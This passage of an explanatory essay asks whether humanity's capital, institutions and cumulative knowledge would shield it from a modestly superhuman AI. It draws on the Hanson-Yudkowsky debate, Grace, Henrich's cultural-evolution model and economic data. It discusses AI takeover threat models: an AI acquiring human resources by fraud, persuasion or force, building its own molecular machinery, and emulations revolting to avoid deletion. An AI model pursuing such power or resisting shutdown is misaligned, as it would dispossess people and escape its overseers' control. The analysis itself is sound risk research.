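# Whether humanity's accumulated capital, institutions and knowledge protect it against modestly superhuman AI

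## The chimpanzee comparison and the argument from what humans already own

Many people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to become better than humans at most kinds of thinking, but they disagree about who would then be in control. A common argument for expecting machines to be in control compares humans with chimpanzees. The two lines separated only a few million years ago, and the species still share most of their genes. Yet humans have cities, medicine and nuclear weapons, and the survival of chimpanzees depends on what humans decide to do with forests. If a modest difference in brains led to such a large difference in power, an AI with a mind modestly better than a human's might gain similar power over humans.

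Critics answer that chimpanzees had no capital, law or science when humans arose, whereas a new AI would arrive among people who have all three and who own the machines it runs on. How much this head start matters depends on whether it would protect people, and for how long.

### The comparison in detail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, defended the comparison against the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book of the exchange ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast). One of Yudkowsky's posts is an imaginary conversation between two observers who have seen everything in the universe except an intelligent creature, and who are trying to predict what early humans will do. The doubter notes that chimpanzees share 95 percent of the human genome. He reasons, plausibly but wrongly,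 that if humans turn out to be good at trading ideas, chimpanzees will be 95 percent as good.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that in humans one improvement to the brain led to the next, from modelling other minds to language to politics, while in chimpanzees this cascade never started. He admitted the details were guesswork. When he debated Hanson in person in 2011, he instead used the analogy of dialling a telephone number, where getting nine-tenths of the digits right does not get you nine-tenths of the person.

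Yudkowsky also thinks that the weaker side cannot foresee how it will lose. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he imagined showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody in 1517. That person would not see that it could cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He considers the gap between humans and chimpanzees similar in kind but much larger.

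People draw two inferences from the chimpanzee comparison. The first is that, since a small change in brains made so much difference, an AI that passes the human level may soon be far beyond it. The second is that a mind better than a human's will take control from humans. The argument from accumulated wealth and knowledge is a reply to the second inference, and it applies to a period in which machines are only somewhat smarter than people.

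Yudkowsky doubts that such a period will last long. In 2008 he expected an AI to become capable of strong self-improvement at about the point where it first exceeds humans, or well before, and he thought his case would hold even if the resulting rise took two years. Hanson took him to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week, which Hanson guessed would require its capability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings. Yudkowsky answered that some years of slower growth would come first. If he is right about what follows those years, humanity's head start will matter only briefly.

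### What humans have accumulated

The *stock* is everything humans have accumulated that gives them power. It has three parts. *Physical capital* consists of durable things people have made to produce other things, such as a baker's oven, power plants, factories, data centers and roads. *Institutions* are the rules and organizations that settle who may own, decide and enforce. The baker's lease is worth something because a court will uphold it. *Cumulative knowledge* is knowledge that generations have built up and that no individual could have discovered alone. The baker uses wheat that farmers bred over thousands of years, and nobody starting from wild grass would get to a loaf of bread in one lifetime.

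The rival is a *modestly superhuman AI*, one somewhat more capable than the best individual humans at most cognitive work, but not more capable than a whole society. It might prepare a family's tax return better than the best accountant in the country and read their X-rays better than the best radiologist, but it could not replace the tax office or the hospital system.

### The reply as five premises

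Several writers have made parts of this reply. In 2008 Hanson pointed out that chimpanzees could not adopt the innovations behind human success, whereas people spread innovations by imitation and communication, so whoever has one first gains less from it. In the 2017 essay that MIRI replied to, François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued that most human intelligence resides in civilization and its tools rather than in brains. In 2020 the essayist Magnus Vinding argued in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that symbolic language and technology that improves on earlier technology were one-time steps from zero to one. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human existence, added that people get most of their power by buying a share of what their society has built up, and that an AI might have to do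 the same.

As a chain of premises, the reply is this:

1. Human power comes mainly from an accumulated stock, not from individual intelligence.
2. A mind modestly above one human cannot reproduce that stock alone.
3. A new AI holds little of the stock in its own right.
4. It cannot quickly take over or outgrow what humans hold.
5. Humans who use AI tools narrow the gap that remains.

Conclusion: a modest cognitive lead would not soon bring an AI the power that humans have over chimpanzees.

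Under premise 1, humans owe their position mostly to what earlier humans left them. If that is right, the difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee brain is a poor guide to what a better brain would achieve alone. But premise 1 alone doesn't show that humans are protected, since an AI could inherit what earlier humans left just as a child does. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at drawing on humanity's store of information and at coordinating with one another. If so, they could compete with humans better than a comparison of individual minds suggests, and the argument that humans are protected would have to rely on the later premises.

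Premise 2, that one mind cannot rebuild the stock alone, is a claim about scale. Hanson measured scale by something like economic product. He argued that because there are about ten orders of magnitude more people than one, whatever can take over the world must be roughly that much bigger than one human. He also cited the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 how computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, however good the few big insights are.

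The case is weaker than it looks, because Engelbart's team had better tools but ordinary brains. Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was treating a computer mouse like a bigger prefrontal cortex. A modestly superhuman AI may also have much greater total capability if its owner runs a great many copies. Grace thinks that AI systems slightly more capable in total than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could.

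Premise 3 is much more plausible for some parts of the stock than for others. An AI may have read much of what humans have written, and so already have much of their knowledge. But a company owns the data center it runs in, and the AI has no property, no vote and no standing to sue.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 4, which contains two claims. The first is that an AI might gain the use of what humans hold, by trade, fraud, persuasion or force. The second is that it might build things of its own and grow faster than humans do. Carl Shulman, a guest in the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, addressed the first possibility in a discussion of brain emulations, which are software copies of human minds. He wrote that the capacity for political or violent action goes more often with numbers, abilities and access to weapons than with formal legal control over capital. He expected the owners of capital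 to lose it unless they had a reliable way of keeping the emulations obedient. His emulations were numerous and had a strong reason to revolt because they faced deletion, but his point applies to ownership in general, since legal title protects an owner only while someone enforces it.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet on the danger of an AI outgrowing humans with a parody, in which a chimpanzee is just one cog in the ecology, so there is no reason to imagine a "superchimp" whose economy could grow faster than the supply of chimpanzee food. Humans are the superchimp in this comparison, and they built such an economy. In the same reply, written for MIRI, he supposed an AI that could design proteins to order and use them to build its own biology and molecular machinery, and he asked why it would still depend on most of what the human economy produces. An AI with that skill would be ahead of all of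 society in at least one field, which is hard to describe as "modestly" superhuman. It remains possible for a modestly superhuman AI to have such a lead, however, because Grace concedes that where results depend on the few most capable people, a machine slightly better than the best of them is ahead of everybody. A lead in one field might be enough to end the AI's dependence on the human economy, if it were the right field.

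Premise 5 depends on whether people can also use what makes an AI powerful. Yudkowsky told Hanson that the important innovations would be improvements to minds, and that a human cannot simply install a better cortical algorithm. Hanson asked why one AI's innovations would not soon spread to others, and why an unfriendly AI would not use them to trade instead of making war. Both seem partly right, since people can use a better design tool or forecasting program but cannot speed up their neurons. The conclusion could hold without this premise, but by a smaller margin.

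### Prevention, delay or a change of form

A *buffer* is an advantage in resources that delays or prevents a loss of power to a more intelligent rival. People who call humanity's accumulated capital, institutions and knowledge a buffer may mean quite different things.

People who make this argument may mean that what humans already own prevents a takeover. For that, humans must stay ahead for as long as the rival exists, not just start with more. Grace questions both the theory that whoever has more control today will have a still larger share tomorrow and the theory that whoever is more intelligent will end up with the larger share even from a poorer start. She knows of no reason to think that intelligence must eventually beat other advantages, but that is not a reason to think it will not.

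They may mean that the stock delays a takeover. A rival that starts with a thousandth of what humans hold, and doubles its holdings relative to theirs every year, catches up in ten years. That delay would help a great deal if people used it to learn how to control AI, but very little otherwise. Grace comes closest to this position. She argues that AI systems of around human ability would not destroy the world immediately and would gain power less easily than people imagine, but that in the long run they might take power anyway if nothing else changed.

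Or they may mean that the stock changes how humans lose power. In the 2011 debate Hanson compared the great transitions of the past. The first humans displaced their rivals almost entirely, because the species had few ways to help each other or share technology. Farming spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world, because it needed a large economy around it. In a world full of trade and law, an AI may likewise find it easier to work, sell and persuade than to build everything from scratch.

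Humans could still lose most of their influence that way. Hanson himself thought that the people of today might end up with a tiny fraction of future income, secured by limited property rights that later beings would enforce to keep the peace among themselves. He considered that plenty to live on. He may be right, but humans would then be in a position close to that of chimpanzees in a well-run reserve.

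Because the conclusion includes the word "soon", it is only a claim about delay. The five premises don't cover the long run, so the argument would need further premises to support a claim about prevention.

### What the argument leaves open

The premises don't address what an AI would want. Grace treats that question separately, asking first whether AI systems will pursue goals in a far-reaching way that leads them to seek power, then whether those goals would be bad, and finally whether such systems could overpower humanity. Humanity's capital affects only how likely an AI is to succeed if it tries to seize power. An AI with no interest in power would not try even if humans owned nothing, while one that wanted power might try however much they owned. Vinding considers the chimpanzee comparison false in many ways, but says his criticism is no reason for complacency about the risks from AI.

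The premises also treat humans as a single owner, but the stock belongs to competing firms and states. Hanson granted that a group that made the last breakthrough in brain emulation when computers were already cheap could gain enormous wealth, and that it might turn that wealth into an overwhelming military advantage if it saw itself in a total war. Everyone else would then have lost to other people, and humanity's collective ownership of the factories would not help them.

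## Whether intelligence or accumulated culture gave humans power over other animals

Premise 1 holds that human power comes mainly from an accumulated stock rather than from individual intelligence. It is first a claim about how humans got ahead of other animals. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard University, has made perhaps the fullest case for it, mainly in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. He thinks that humans who had learned nothing from others would be little better than apes at working out how to survive. On his account, humans got ahead because they learn from one another so well that each generation starts with much of what the last one knew.

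Henrich thinks brains mattered too, and that brains and culture enlarged each other. Once a group had know-how worth learning, such as ways of cooking and hunting, those who learned well from others left more children. Natural selection therefore favoured bigger brains and better learners, and better learners let the group keep more know-how. Most species never start this cycle, because a big brain needs a lot of food and brings little benefit while there is little to learn from others. Henrich suggests, though he admits this is speculative, that our ancestors started it partly by moving from the trees to the ground, where their hands were free and predators drove them into larger groups.

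European explorers have starved in places where other people lived well. Henrich cites their history against the view that people can live almost anywhere because they are good at reasoning through new problems, with learning from others as a useful addition. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, the home of the Yandruwandha people, who gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. When the explorers ground nardoo for themselves, they probably left out steps that protect against an enzyme in the plant that destroys vitamin B1. They wasted away while eating plenty of nardoo. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

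A few disasters can't show what a more intelligent explorer would have managed, and these three were already exhausted. But they had every reason to work out how to prepare the plant and did not, while their neighbours had learned how from earlier generations.

### Comparing apes with children

If humans' main advantage over apes is that they learn better from others, young children should surpass apes at social tasks before they do at physical ones. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who had not yet learned to read or gone to school. The physical tests included finding hidden food, comparing quantities and using a stick as a tool. The social tests included copying a solution and following another's gaze. Children and chimpanzees did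 about equally well on the physical tests, getting about 68 percent right. On the social tests, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes about half as many.

The equal scores on the physical tests reflect the children's age. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose an age at which children's physical skills are about the same as those of chimpanzees. Older children do far better. So the experiment shows that social skills develop first in humans, which fits Henrich's account, but it doesn't show that adult humans reason about the physical world no better than chimpanzees. It also doesn't show how much of a child's later progress comes from a growing brain and how much from teaching.

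In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four a puzzle box that opened in three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. One of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage after more than 30 hours, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. Dean and colleagues found that the children who did well were those who taught, imitated and shared with one another, which the chimpanzees and capuchins hardly did.

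The experiment supports Henrich less strongly than it appears to, because nobody had checked whether a child alone could open the box. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, a later study on which Dean also worked, tested this and found that children could reach the last stage without help from others. Part of the children's advantage may therefore have been ordinary problem-solving. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner also warned against concluding that chimpanzees have no cumulative culture. She thinks they have the right elements but take longer to invent a new behaviour and to pass it on.

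Two experiments in 2024 made the difference between humans and other animals look even less absolute. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia, 66 animals in total, a box that released food only after several steps in the right order. None solved it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that a bee could open only by first making a move that earned it nothing. No bee discovered this alone, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first move. Yet a third of the untrained bees that watched these demonstrators learned the whole sequence.

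So animals with very small brains can learn from others what they apparently cannot invent. In both experiments, though, humans supplied the invention, and no chimpanzee or bee improved it. Animals seem unable to make one improvement after another while keeping the earlier ones.

One reason may be that chimpanzees copy badly. Henrich and Tennie's *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans* describes a large study with eight tasks. In each task, a demonstrator solved a problem in one of two ways, and the researchers recorded which way the observer then chose. Two-year-old children copied on their first attempt. The 36 apes showed signs of copying only when the researchers pooled many attempts, and then only in half of the tasks. Chimpanzees are also reluctant to change methods. In another experiment, they paid attention to the method most of their group used but kept using their own, switching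 only when the new method brought five times as much food.

Small differences in copying accuracy add up along a chain of learners. Lewis and Laland (2012) examined this idea formally in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on how suddenly AI might improve, gives a simple illustration. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes on average at the tenth learner. With a 95 percent chance, it comes at the twentieth, so halving the error rate gives the group twice as long to improve the skill before losing it.

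### A model of how skills build up or disappear

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned this into a mathematical model. Suppose N people in a group all try to learn to make nets by copying the best net-maker. Most end up worse than the person they copied, and α (alpha) is how far a typical learner falls short. But luck, mistakes and experiments make learners' results vary, and β (beta) measures how widely they spread. A few learners end up better than their teacher. The next generation copies the best of these, and the process repeats.

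Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the side of high skill. With that curve, the best of N people is on average β × ln N above the group's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. People who copy the best then lose α − βε on average, where ε (epsilon) is a constant of about 0.577. Adding the gain and subtracting the loss gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

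Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The group accumulates skill if the result is positive and gradually loses it if the result is negative. Henrich used N = 1,000 as an example. He started with an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants of Tasmania, left out children, and counted only one sex because men and women did different work. With 1,000 learners, the bracket comes to 7.485. Each generation, skill then falls by about half of β if α is 8 times β, and grows by about half of β if α is 7 times β.

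The table gives the change per generation in multiples of β for three group sizes.

| Number of learners | α/β = 6 | α/β = 7 | α/β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.82 | −1.82 | −2.82 |
| 1,000 | +1.48 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 4,000 | +2.87 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

A group needs more than e^(α/β − ε) learners to accumulate a skill. That is about 1,670 when α/β is 8 and about 620 when it is 7.

Henrich assumed that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities and varied only the number of learners, but the abilities can be varied in his model too. If slightly better memory or closer attention lowered the ratio of α to β from 8 to 7, a group that stayed at 1,000 people and had always lost its more difficult skills would begin to build on them. A small change in brains could therefore have started a process that ended in an enormous difference in power. This is an inference from the model, and nobody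 knows the numbers for early humans. Henrich only hoped that archaeologists would one day estimate α and β for particular tools by experiment.

If the inference is right, it explains why a modest difference in brains led to a huge difference in power, which is the fact the chimpanzee comparison relies on. On this explanation, the improvement in brains mattered so much only because it took the group across a threshold, so brains need not be that powerful in themselves.

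### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than Aboriginal Australians on the mainland. People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

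Some of the difference seems to have come from losses. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, although Henrich notes that some researchers think the earlier fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

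In the model, isolation left each Tasmanian with fewer people to learn from. A skill with a ratio of 8 improves among 4,000 learners and decays among 1,000, while an easier skill improves in both cases. That would explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while more difficult crafts declined. A gifted individual might reinvent a lost technique, but too few others would copy it well enough to preserve it.

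Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools in their cold maritime climate. Henrich replies that the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived even further south and hunted much the same kinds of animals, had bows, barbed fishing spears, seal nets and tailored clothes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with the continent to their north.

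This argument has drawn severe criticism. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for what they had to do. He thinks people are more likely to drop a skill because they have changed how they get food, or because it takes too long to learn, than because they lack experts to copy.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed both the model and the evidence. In the small societies that anthropologists have studied, children learn mostly from their parents rather than from the best expert. When Vaesen and colleagues simulated groups in which people learned only from a parent, or copied whatever was most common, group size no longer affected skill. They also argue that bone points are the only thing the Tasmanians are known to have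 stopped making. Making one involves breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, which is easier than building the seaworthy bark canoes that Tasmanians continued to build. Finally, they found eight studies that tested whether larger populations have more complex culture while accounting for another possible cause, and only two of the eight found that they do.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), replied that the original paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best expert only one time in ten, for example, the right-hand side of the equation shrinks to a tenth, so skill changes more slowly but the threshold between growth and decay stays the same. The effect disappears only if nobody ever copies a more successful person, and Henrich and colleagues cite foragers who learn from great hunters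 as well as from their fathers. They add that several laboratory experiments have found that larger groups accumulate more skill, and that the six studies counted the people in each group, whereas the theory is about how many people share information, which may include people in neighbouring groups.

The reply by Henrich and colleagues seems convincing on the mathematics but less so on Tasmania, because it leaves the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper. The Tasmanians' toolkit of 24 items is strikingly small, but if they lost only bone points and never had most of the other items they lacked, it is weak evidence that skills decay in small groups. This doubt also makes the idea of a threshold less secure.

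These criticisms do little to weaken Premise 1. The critics suggest other causes for the differences between societies, such as the risk of running out of food or the number of specialists a society can support. Nobody in the dispute suggests that the people of Tasmania were less intelligent than the people across the strait. Both sides are trying to explain why groups with the same brains ended up with very different amounts of technology.

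### Whether the step can happen again

Vinding argues that the great leap in ability happened between the first humans and people today, over thousands of years in which brains presumably changed little, rather than between chimpanzees and the first humans. An early human could have learned physics, but nobody was there to teach it. Humans have since gone from having no physics to predicting the motions of the planets very accurately, so a later mind, such as an AI, can only make the predictions somewhat better. Likewise, people once used only the energy they digested, and now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. More energy would help, but in his view nobody can repeat the step from nothing to something.

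Readers commenting on a discussion between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar claim. Humans created their culture separately from other animals, but one reader argued that an AI that accumulated knowledge slightly faster than humans would have no reason to start from nothing and would become one more contributor to the human economy, like a brilliant professor or a worker whom employers can copy.

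*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more precise reason why the leap happened only once. An animal passes on its genes, but nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies. The essay assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or more than a billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment. If culture preserved even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. These numbers are illustrative guesses, but the argument would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of a thousand. AI developers do not discard almost everything at each step, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

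These arguments make it less likely that an AI slightly better than humans would repeat the human leap over other animals in the same way, but they don't show that its advantage would be harmless. The British who colonized Tasmania and the people already living there both had language and inherited technology, so a difference of degree was enough for one to dispossess the other. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum also accepts that AI might still improve very fast by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research or gathering their own data.

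Vinding's chess example has the same weakness. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, the best human ever reached 2882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3600. He concludes that the best humans are much closer to the ceiling than to beginners. But by his own figures, a player 700 points behind would win only about 1.5 percent of the time, so a gap that is small compared with the range of human ability can still mean losing nearly every game.

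### What better brains add

Culture may have needed better brains first. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* considers three explanations for why chimpanzees never developed anything like human culture. The first is that it would have been of little use to them, because animals that reason and cooperate less well make too many errors when passing on knowledge. The second, close to Christiano's view that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, is that natural selection did not directly favour cultural skills. The third is that such skills were too complex for a chimpanzee's brain to acquire. The essay gives these probabilities of 40, 45 and 15 percent of being the most important, which it calls very rough estimates. Under the first and third explanations, which total 55 percent, culture depended on general intelligence.

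Better brains may also speed up accumulation after it has started, as Henrich's equation illustrates. With 1,000 learners, lowering the ratio of α to β from 7 to 6 triples the rate at which skill grows. Without that improvement, the group would need about 2,700 learners to match this rate. With a million learners, however, the same improvement makes growth only about 14 percent faster, because skill in so large a group already grows quickly. That seems to support Vinding's view, since a modest improvement would then add little to a civilization of billions.

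But as a society moves on from nets to jet engines, each new skill is harder to copy, and the ratio rises until progress stalls. Close to that point, a small improvement in ability again makes a large difference, even in a very large population. The history of stone and bone tools cannot show whether humanity is close to that point.

An AI would also differ from an improved human brain. In the discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano, another commenter pointed out that most of what slows humans' accumulation of knowledge is biological. People sleep, grow old, die and have to teach their successors almost everything from the beginning. A company that copies a trained AI gets another one with everything the first had learned. In Henrich's terms, both α and β would be zero for that knowledge, so a small number of copies could keep it without loss. Copying alone would not improve the knowledge,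 so the AIs would have to make progress through research and experiment.

The evidence therefore supports premise 1 as a claim about what humans needed. Without an accumulated stock, people with modern brains would still be foragers with few tools, or dead. But the fact that humans needed this stock does not show that more intelligence would add little to it now. Comparing humans with chimpanzees cannot show how much more intelligence would add, because the two species differ in both brains and culture. A better test is to compare people who have access to the same culture but differ in intelligence.

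## How much individual intelligence matters among people who share a society

Grace uses a thought experiment to separate a person's intelligence from the society around them. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob has average intelligence and lives in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, as well as furniture, electronics and information. Bob also finds it far easier to cooperate with strangers, because he has banks and instant messages, while Alice has an occasional gathering of several tribes.

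The comparison shows that a very large difference in what people inherit outweighs a large difference in intelligence. It doesn't show how much intelligence matters among people who inherit the same things, because it includes no genius from Bob's America. It also compares what Alice and Bob can do, not how much power they have over other people. Bob's neighbours can order the same drinks, so his comforts give him no power over them, whereas Alice may have been the most influential person for miles around. An AI would start in Bob's world, and its rivals would be the people of its own time.

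### The same worker in two countries

Migration is a real version of the thought experiment, because it changes a person's surroundings and leaves the person much the same. *Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2016) uses data from around 2000 on about 890,000 workers in 42 developing countries and about 620,000 people from those countries who lived in the United States. It focuses on men aged 35 to 39 with 9 to 12 years of schooling, all of it completed in their home country, and adjusts wages for price differences. For the median country, a man who had moved to the United States earned 4.5 times as much as a similar man who had stayed.

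Some of that difference might arise because people who migrate are more able or more determined than those who stay. Clemens and colleagues chose men with little schooling partly for this reason, since a janitor probably earns little extra for hidden talents. They used theory and evidence about who migrates to estimate the least that the same man could expect to gain by moving. For the median country, moving would multiply his wage by at least 3.95. This minimum ranged from 1.7 for Morocco to 16.4 for Yemen. The average gain, weighted by each country's working-age population, was at least $13,700 a year.

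Clemens and colleagues call this gain the place premium. It comes from working with better equipment, in better-organized firms and for richer customers, since the migrant brings no machines and makes no discoveries. But he needs permission to enter, and in 2015 there were 288 qualified applicants for each American diversity visa. Where workers can move freely between regions, real wages rarely differ by a factor of more than 1.5, so much of the place premium probably exists because most people cannot move to where wages are high. A society's accumulated capital, institutions and knowledge make an ordinary person far more productive, but only if the people who control them let him use them.

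### Splitting the gap between rich and poor countries

The migrant's higher wage does not reveal which part of the stock raised it. Economists try to answer that by dividing the gap in output between countries into parts, a method called development accounting. Hall and Jones (1999), in *Why Do Some Countries Produce So Much More Output per Worker*, assumed that every country produces according to the same formula:

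Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

Y is the country's output, K is its physical capital, and H is its labour, adjusted for schooling. A is productivity, or how much the country produces from a given amount of capital and labour. The exponent α (alpha) sets the weight of capital. Hall and Jones took it to be one third, which roughly fits the national accounts of rich countries.

H is the number of workers, L, multiplied by a factor for their average years of schooling. Wage studies suggested that each of the first four years of schooling makes a worker about 13.4 percent more efficient, each of the next four about 10.1 percent, and each later year about 6.8 percent.

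Dividing both sides of the formula by Y^α and rearranging gives output per worker as a product of three terms:

Y/L = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × (H/L) × A

With α at one third, the first term is the square root of the ratio of capital to output. The second term is schooling per worker. Nobody can measure A directly, so Hall and Jones calculated it as whatever the other two terms leave unexplained, which is why economists call it the residual.

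In 1988 India's capital term was 0.709 of the American one, its schooling term was 0.454 and its productivity term (the residual) was 0.267. Their product is 0.086, so the average Indian worker produced 8.6 percent as much as the average American worker. If India had matched American productivity with its own capital and schooling, that share would have been about 32 percent (0.709 × 0.454).

The table shows how many times higher the United States was on each term in 1988.

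| United States compared with | Output per worker | Capital term | Schooling term | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 35 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| India | 11.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Soviet Union | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The Soviet Union had more capital relative to its output than the United States did, yet its workers produced less than half as much, so a shortage of machines cannot explain the gap. *The Neoclassical Revival in Growth Economics*, which covers 98 countries, similarly attributes half or more of the differences in output per worker in 1985 to productivity.

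The formula understates the importance of physical capital. A country that becomes more productive can also afford more machines, and because Hall and Jones measured capital relative to output, they credited those extra machines to productivity. They suggest that the residual may also include the quality of schooling, training at work, the age of machines and the technology firms use. It may include waste too, since a country where theft is common spends some of its capital on fences and security systems instead of factories.

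The residual could in principle include differences in workers' ability, but the place premium makes this unlikely to be the main explanation. If workers in poor countries produced little because of something about them, their wages would not quadruple when they moved.

Hall and Jones think institutions are the deeper cause. They scored 127 countries on law and order, bureaucratic quality, corruption, the risk that the government seizes property or breaks contracts, and openness to trade. They estimate that the difference in scores between Niger and the United States is more than enough to explain the 35-fold gap in output. But rich countries can afford better courts, so wealth might cause good institutions. To account for this, Hall and Jones treated geography and language as signs of western European influence and used only the part of the score that these predict. Western Europeans also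 brought technical knowledge and trading connections, so the estimated effect of institutions may include some of the effects of these.

All this makes premise 1 more plausible and suggests that much of the stock's value lies in how people organize their work and what they know. A list of a country's factories would not include that value, and someone who stole only the factories would not get it.

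### Losing buildings and losing people

Wars and disasters sometimes destroy one part of what a society has accumulated and leave the rest. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared two losses to German science. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, and Allied bombs later destroyed some of the buildings where others worked. Losing 10 percent of scientists lowered scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied), and the decline lasted. Losing 10 percent of physical capital lowered it by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output recovered.

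Cities can recover from physical destruction too. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that most Japanese cities had regained their rank by population within about fifteen years of the Allied bombing. Population is not a measure of wealth, but people would hardly have returned in such numbers to places that could not support them. The survivors could rebuild because they still knew their trades and the country still had firms and a working state.

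Science has since come to rely more on expensive equipment, and buildings may matter more than they did in the 1940s. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, in which scientists who lost specialized equipment had a substantial and lasting fall in output. A laboratory may have built such equipment over many years to suit its own experiments, so money alone does not replace it quickly. Whether others can supply a replacement may therefore explain the difference between Waldinger's result and this one better than whether the loss is physical.

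Waldinger's results also contain some evidence against the view that individuals matter little. He found that dismissing star scientists reduced output much more than dismissing others. Part of the reason may be that stars attract good colleagues, in which case a department loses more than one person's ideas when a star leaves. Even so, a few exceptional people made a large difference to what the people around them achieved.

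### Cleverer people in the same country

If intelligence brought great power to people who share the same capital, institutions and knowledge, the cleverest people in a country should be far richer or more powerful than everyone else. Grace thinks they are not. She cites estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those with the average IQ of 100. About one person in forty scores 130 or more.

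That gain is similar in dollars to the place premium of at least $13,700, though the two figures come from different years and price levels. But it would raise earnings of $50,000 by only 12 to 37 percent, while the migrant from the median country earns about four times as much as before. An average worker thus gains proportionally far more from entering a rich society than one of its members gains from being unusually clever.

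Grace adds that elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average, and that Mensa, a club for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She argues that people get most of their power by buying a share of what society has built up. If so, someone twice as clever as anybody else would get a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, rather than technology twice as good.

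These facts are evidence against the idea that a clever person easily gains control, but they are weaker evidence about how much clever people change the world. A scientist who discovers a new antibiotic may earn a good salary while millions of strangers get most of the benefit. Grace notes that writers, actors and comedians, who display their intelligence, become rich and famous more often than scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world. She takes this as a sign that intelligence is not so useful for strategy, but admits it may only reflect which professions give huge rewards to a few winners. Scientists may also earn less because other people get most of the value of their work. An AI would likewise enrich others if its owner sold its work, but not if it kept its discoveries to itself.

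Clever people may also fail to gain power because they do not seek it. Many prefer mathematics to politics, and the earnings figures do not show whether a person tried to become powerful and failed or never tried. Even an ambitious genius has only one body and a normal working day, and has to persuade other people to do the rest.

### Whether the range of human minds is too narrow to tell

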